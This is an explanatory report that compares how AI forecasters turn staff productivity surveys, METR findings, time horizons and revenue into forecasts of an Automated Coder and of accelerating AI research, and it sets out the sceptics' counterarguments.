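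Anthropic published its staff's 4x estimate a few days later, and Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He estimated, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55x for all research labour and 1.75x for research engineering. He also forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. If he believed the 4x figure, his median date would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Most of that change would come from learning that today's models were closer to an Automated Coder than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

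Greenblatt converts labour uplift into the pace of AI progress in two steps. First, he raises the uplift to the power 0.55 to estimate how much faster algorithmic research goes when the compute for experiments is held fixed. An uplift of 4x gives 2.15x. He then assumes that algorithms drive two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up, drive the other third. The overall pace is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x. His own uplift estimate of 1.55x gives about 1.2x the same way.

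Forecasters disagree widely about how much uplift would double the pace of progress:

| Source | Uplift needed | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5x | Research and development |
| Greenblatt | About 5x | All AI progress, including larger training runs |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8x | All AI progress |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Roughly 40x | Overall progress |

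Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponent but gets a lower number because he leaves out progress from larger training runs. The 40x comes from Anthropic's remark that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. By Greenblatt's formula, a real 40x would make progress more than five times as fast. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may have meant something looser, such as what staff would answer in a casual poll, and he asked the company to publish its model or let a third party review it. A company that expects to need 40x would find a poll result of 10x reassuring, while Greenblatt's formula would put 10x well past the threshold for doubling the pace.

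METR's November findings don't fit easily with Greenblatt's April numbers. The findings imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, which would require an uplift of about 4.2x in his formula. Either Anthropic's staff gained far more between April and October than he expected, labour counts for more than he assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

### The AI Futures Project's method

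The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote AI 2027, has put staff surveys at the center of its forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Their model originally extrapolated METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. But they couldn't say what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether it would be finite. They also found that the forecast depends heavily on how fast the trend will bend upwards, which people disagree strongly about.

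In their update for the second quarter of 2026, the forecasters added two other methods, one based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies) and one based on revenue. They give coding uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of what its value would be when an Automated Coder arrives.

The simple version of the uplift method tracks the gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is 2x today and that the gain doubles every five months. Uplift would therefore rise to 3x after five months, 5x after ten and 9x after fifteen. He puts an Automated Coder at 20x uplift, which this rule reaches after about 21 months.

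Kokotajlo reached his 2x estimate by weighing several sources. He took a rough lower bound of 1.04x from METR's follow-up trial, Anthropic's staff reported 4x, and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. He does not list code share or lines per engineer among his sources.

Kokotajlo also used Anthropic's surveys to estimate how fast uplift is growing. Anthropic's staff reported 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling roughly every two months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and after correcting for this, the project estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the estimate to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly.

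Kokotajlo argues that staff bias has little effect on the growth rate unless the bias is growing. That is true if staff exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time, but not if they exaggerate their total speed by the same proportion. If every answer is 1.2 times too high, the real figures are about 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain doubled about every five weeks. When the early uplift is close to 1x, a small error in it greatly changes the doubling time.

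The two surveys also cover different groups. The 1.25x is the median for Anthropic's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4x is a geometric mean from a poll of research staff. The average in Anthropic's broader August 2025 survey was 1.5x. With 1.5x as the starting point and the same seven-month interval, the raw doubling time would be about 2.7 months instead of two.

The next table gives the number of months until coding uplift reaches 20x, for different values of today's uplift and of the time the gain takes to double:

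| Coding uplift today | Doubles every 3.5 months | Doubles every 5 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.5x | 18 | 26 | 37 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 19 |

If today's uplift is 1.5x instead of 2x, the forecast date moves by only five months. It moves by more if the doubling time is off by two months. A forecaster who distrusts the 4x figure can therefore still arrive at an early date if she accepts the growth rate from the polls.

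Later polls fit the faster growth rate. Staff reported 12x in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. A rise from 4x in March to 12x in October means the gain doubled about every 3.7 months. But the 12x level is hard to believe, because if coding uplift were that high, Kokotajlo's rule would put the Automated Coder about four months away.

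The full AI Futures model shortens the doubling time as AI automates more coding tasks, accounts for growth in compute and staff, and uses a median uplift of 32x instead of 20x for an Automated Coder. Its revenue method relies less on people's estimates of their own speed. Leading companies' annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on other factors, such as profit margins and how much compute goes to customers.

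All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would push the dates back.

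### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 forecasters also check their forecasts against what has happened since. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This multiplier covers progress in algorithms but not gains from larger training runs.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. Time horizons were almost exactly on pace with a central run of the forecasters' timelines model, but at 66% of the pace on their original published graph, which contained an error.

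Software uplift was also behind the scenario's forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. They wrote the scenario before METR's first trial came out. They now think that uplift in late 2025 was about where they had thought it was in early 2025.

This revision produced a low score of 17% for uplift. One of the graders explained why in a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter: they had compared their new estimate for February 2026 with their old estimate for April 2025. For example, if the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.5x, and the revised estimates had it rising from 1.05x to 1.25x, the actual rise of 0.2 would be two thirds of the predicted 0.3. But measured from the old starting point of 1.2x, uplift would have risen by only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction. The low score therefore reflects the mistaken starting point more than slow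 growth.

By the second-quarter update, the overall pace had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Uplift was still much further behind than the other measures, partly for the same reason.

If AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, as METR's November report suggests, and algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, then software research was going about 2.2 times as fast. That is faster than the 1.9x the scenario reaches two months later. The low end of METR's range gives only about 1.4x, which would still be behind the scenario.

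The graders and METR measured different things. The graders gave their best guesses of uplift, while METR started from benchmark scores at one company and judged how much of the acceleration AI had caused. According to Infobae, METR warned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the assessment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

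### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but he argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

This claim can be read as putting today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. A 10% improvement in AI then leads to a further 1% to 2%, which leads to another 0.1% to 0.4%. The total levels off at about 11% to 12.5%, so AI adds to progress without causing a runaway.

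The economic model of Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar result when it accounts for scarce compute, with a feedback loop about a fifth as strong as self-sustaining acceleration would need. Without the compute limit, the loop is still too weak, but it has more than half the strength needed.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's four main arguments. The first is that OpenAI's data show its agents automating only short pieces of research. The second is that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last. Third, he expects faster progress to need exponentially more compute and money for the same reason. The fourth is that AI progress has shown no sign of accelerating.

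METR's report, published about six weeks after Naam's essay, is strong evidence against the fourth argument, at least for Anthropic. It provides much less evidence about the other three, since progress can double in speed without compounding. METR saw no major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

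The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it took more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models failed at four-digit sums in 2023 and, by his account, solved one of the field's most famous open problems in 2026. He thinks AI succeeds in both fields by persistently working through easy gains that people have missed.

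AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction to weaken the self-improvement loop. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding agents and compute to a problem also adds loss and repetition. This would help explain how a company could run tens of thousands of agents but speed up its work by a much smaller factor. Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

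Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised language models as unreliable. He argues that they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that making them larger doesn't fix this. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, and a person who can't predict where the error will be has to check everything.

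Agents can often recover from mistakes, though, depending on the task. Greenblatt found that when results are easy to check, AI systems can make large errors, notice that something isn't working and still finish projects that would take experts months. He saw much less progress on tasks that are hard to check. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger for research judgement than for the kind of coding that makes up a line count.

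*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even fast progress in AI does not necessarily bring fast economic change. New methods have to become useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which they do slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors.

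The study by Demirer and colleagues fits this argument, since it found that AI tools raised developers' commits far more than their releases. But the argument is mainly about the wider economy. An AI company that writes a better training tool can start using it the same week, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if AI research speeds up a great deal.

### Forecasters who start from other evidence

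Several forecasters rely mostly on what AI systems can do and much less on the companies' accounts of how fast their staff work. Ajeya Cotra of METR based her January 2026 forecasts of software engineering on time horizons. Weeks later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecasts already felt much too conservative. According to thezvi, she said after METR's November report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

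In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also starts from time horizons. He pointed out that they had risen from about 6 hours in 2025 to about 12 hours in 2026, and that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. But time horizons cover tasks with a clear result, and OpenAI's agents often needed human help with research tasks of similar length. METR's benchmark is also running out of hard tasks, and Greenblatt considered it mostly saturated by April.

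Greenblatt's own largest update in 2026 also came from this kind of evidence. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. One of his main changes of view was that he now expected much stronger results on very large software projects that are easy to check.

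Epoch AI graded forecasters' predictions of 2025 benchmark scores. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But a forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off because she doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. Naam concedes that he could be wrong. He cites evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

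Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, considered model capabilities, company revenue and researcher productivity after the release of Mythos Preview. He concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating. He argued that Mythos Preview was a single data point that an unusually large training run could explain, and that revenue growth might slow now that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

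Better figures may not bring these forecasters closer to agreement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that experts hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can fit the same automation data into opposite forecasts. For example, someone who thinks the remaining tasks will soon be automated would see a rise in the share of research work that Claude leads as a step towards full automation. Someone who thinks those tasks are the bottleneck would expect the same rise and still predict a plateau.

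### The weight each figure gets

| Figure | How forecasters use it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Greenblatt treats it as a signal worth tracking, and Kokotajlo doesn't list it as a source | Low |
| Output multiple | Kwa turns 8x more code into about 2.5x uplift, though some colleagues at METR disagree | Low to moderate |
| Staff uplift | The AI Futures Project lowers the level and uses the growth rate, and METR treats informal polls as very weak evidence | High for the AI Futures Project, low for METR |
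| Time horizon | Cotra and Clark rely on it, and the AI Futures Project keeps it as one of three methods | High, but harder to measure as models improve |
| Overall progress | METR uses it to test for acceleration, and Naam cites its steadiness as evidence against a runaway | High |

The weights in the table are rough judgements, because few of these forecasters publish a number for each source. They largely reflect a trade-off between how well a figure is measured and how closely it relates to the speed of research. Companies can count lines of code precisely, but the count is only loosely related to research progress. Staff uplift is much more closely related, but forecasters trust it least.

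Greenblatt thinks better surveys could narrow this disagreement. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting than from a representative sample of staff. He also wants a third party to ask employees, managers and leaders at several companies the same questions. Credible evidence of a real 4x uplift in April would have brought his median date for an Automated Coder forward by almost three years.
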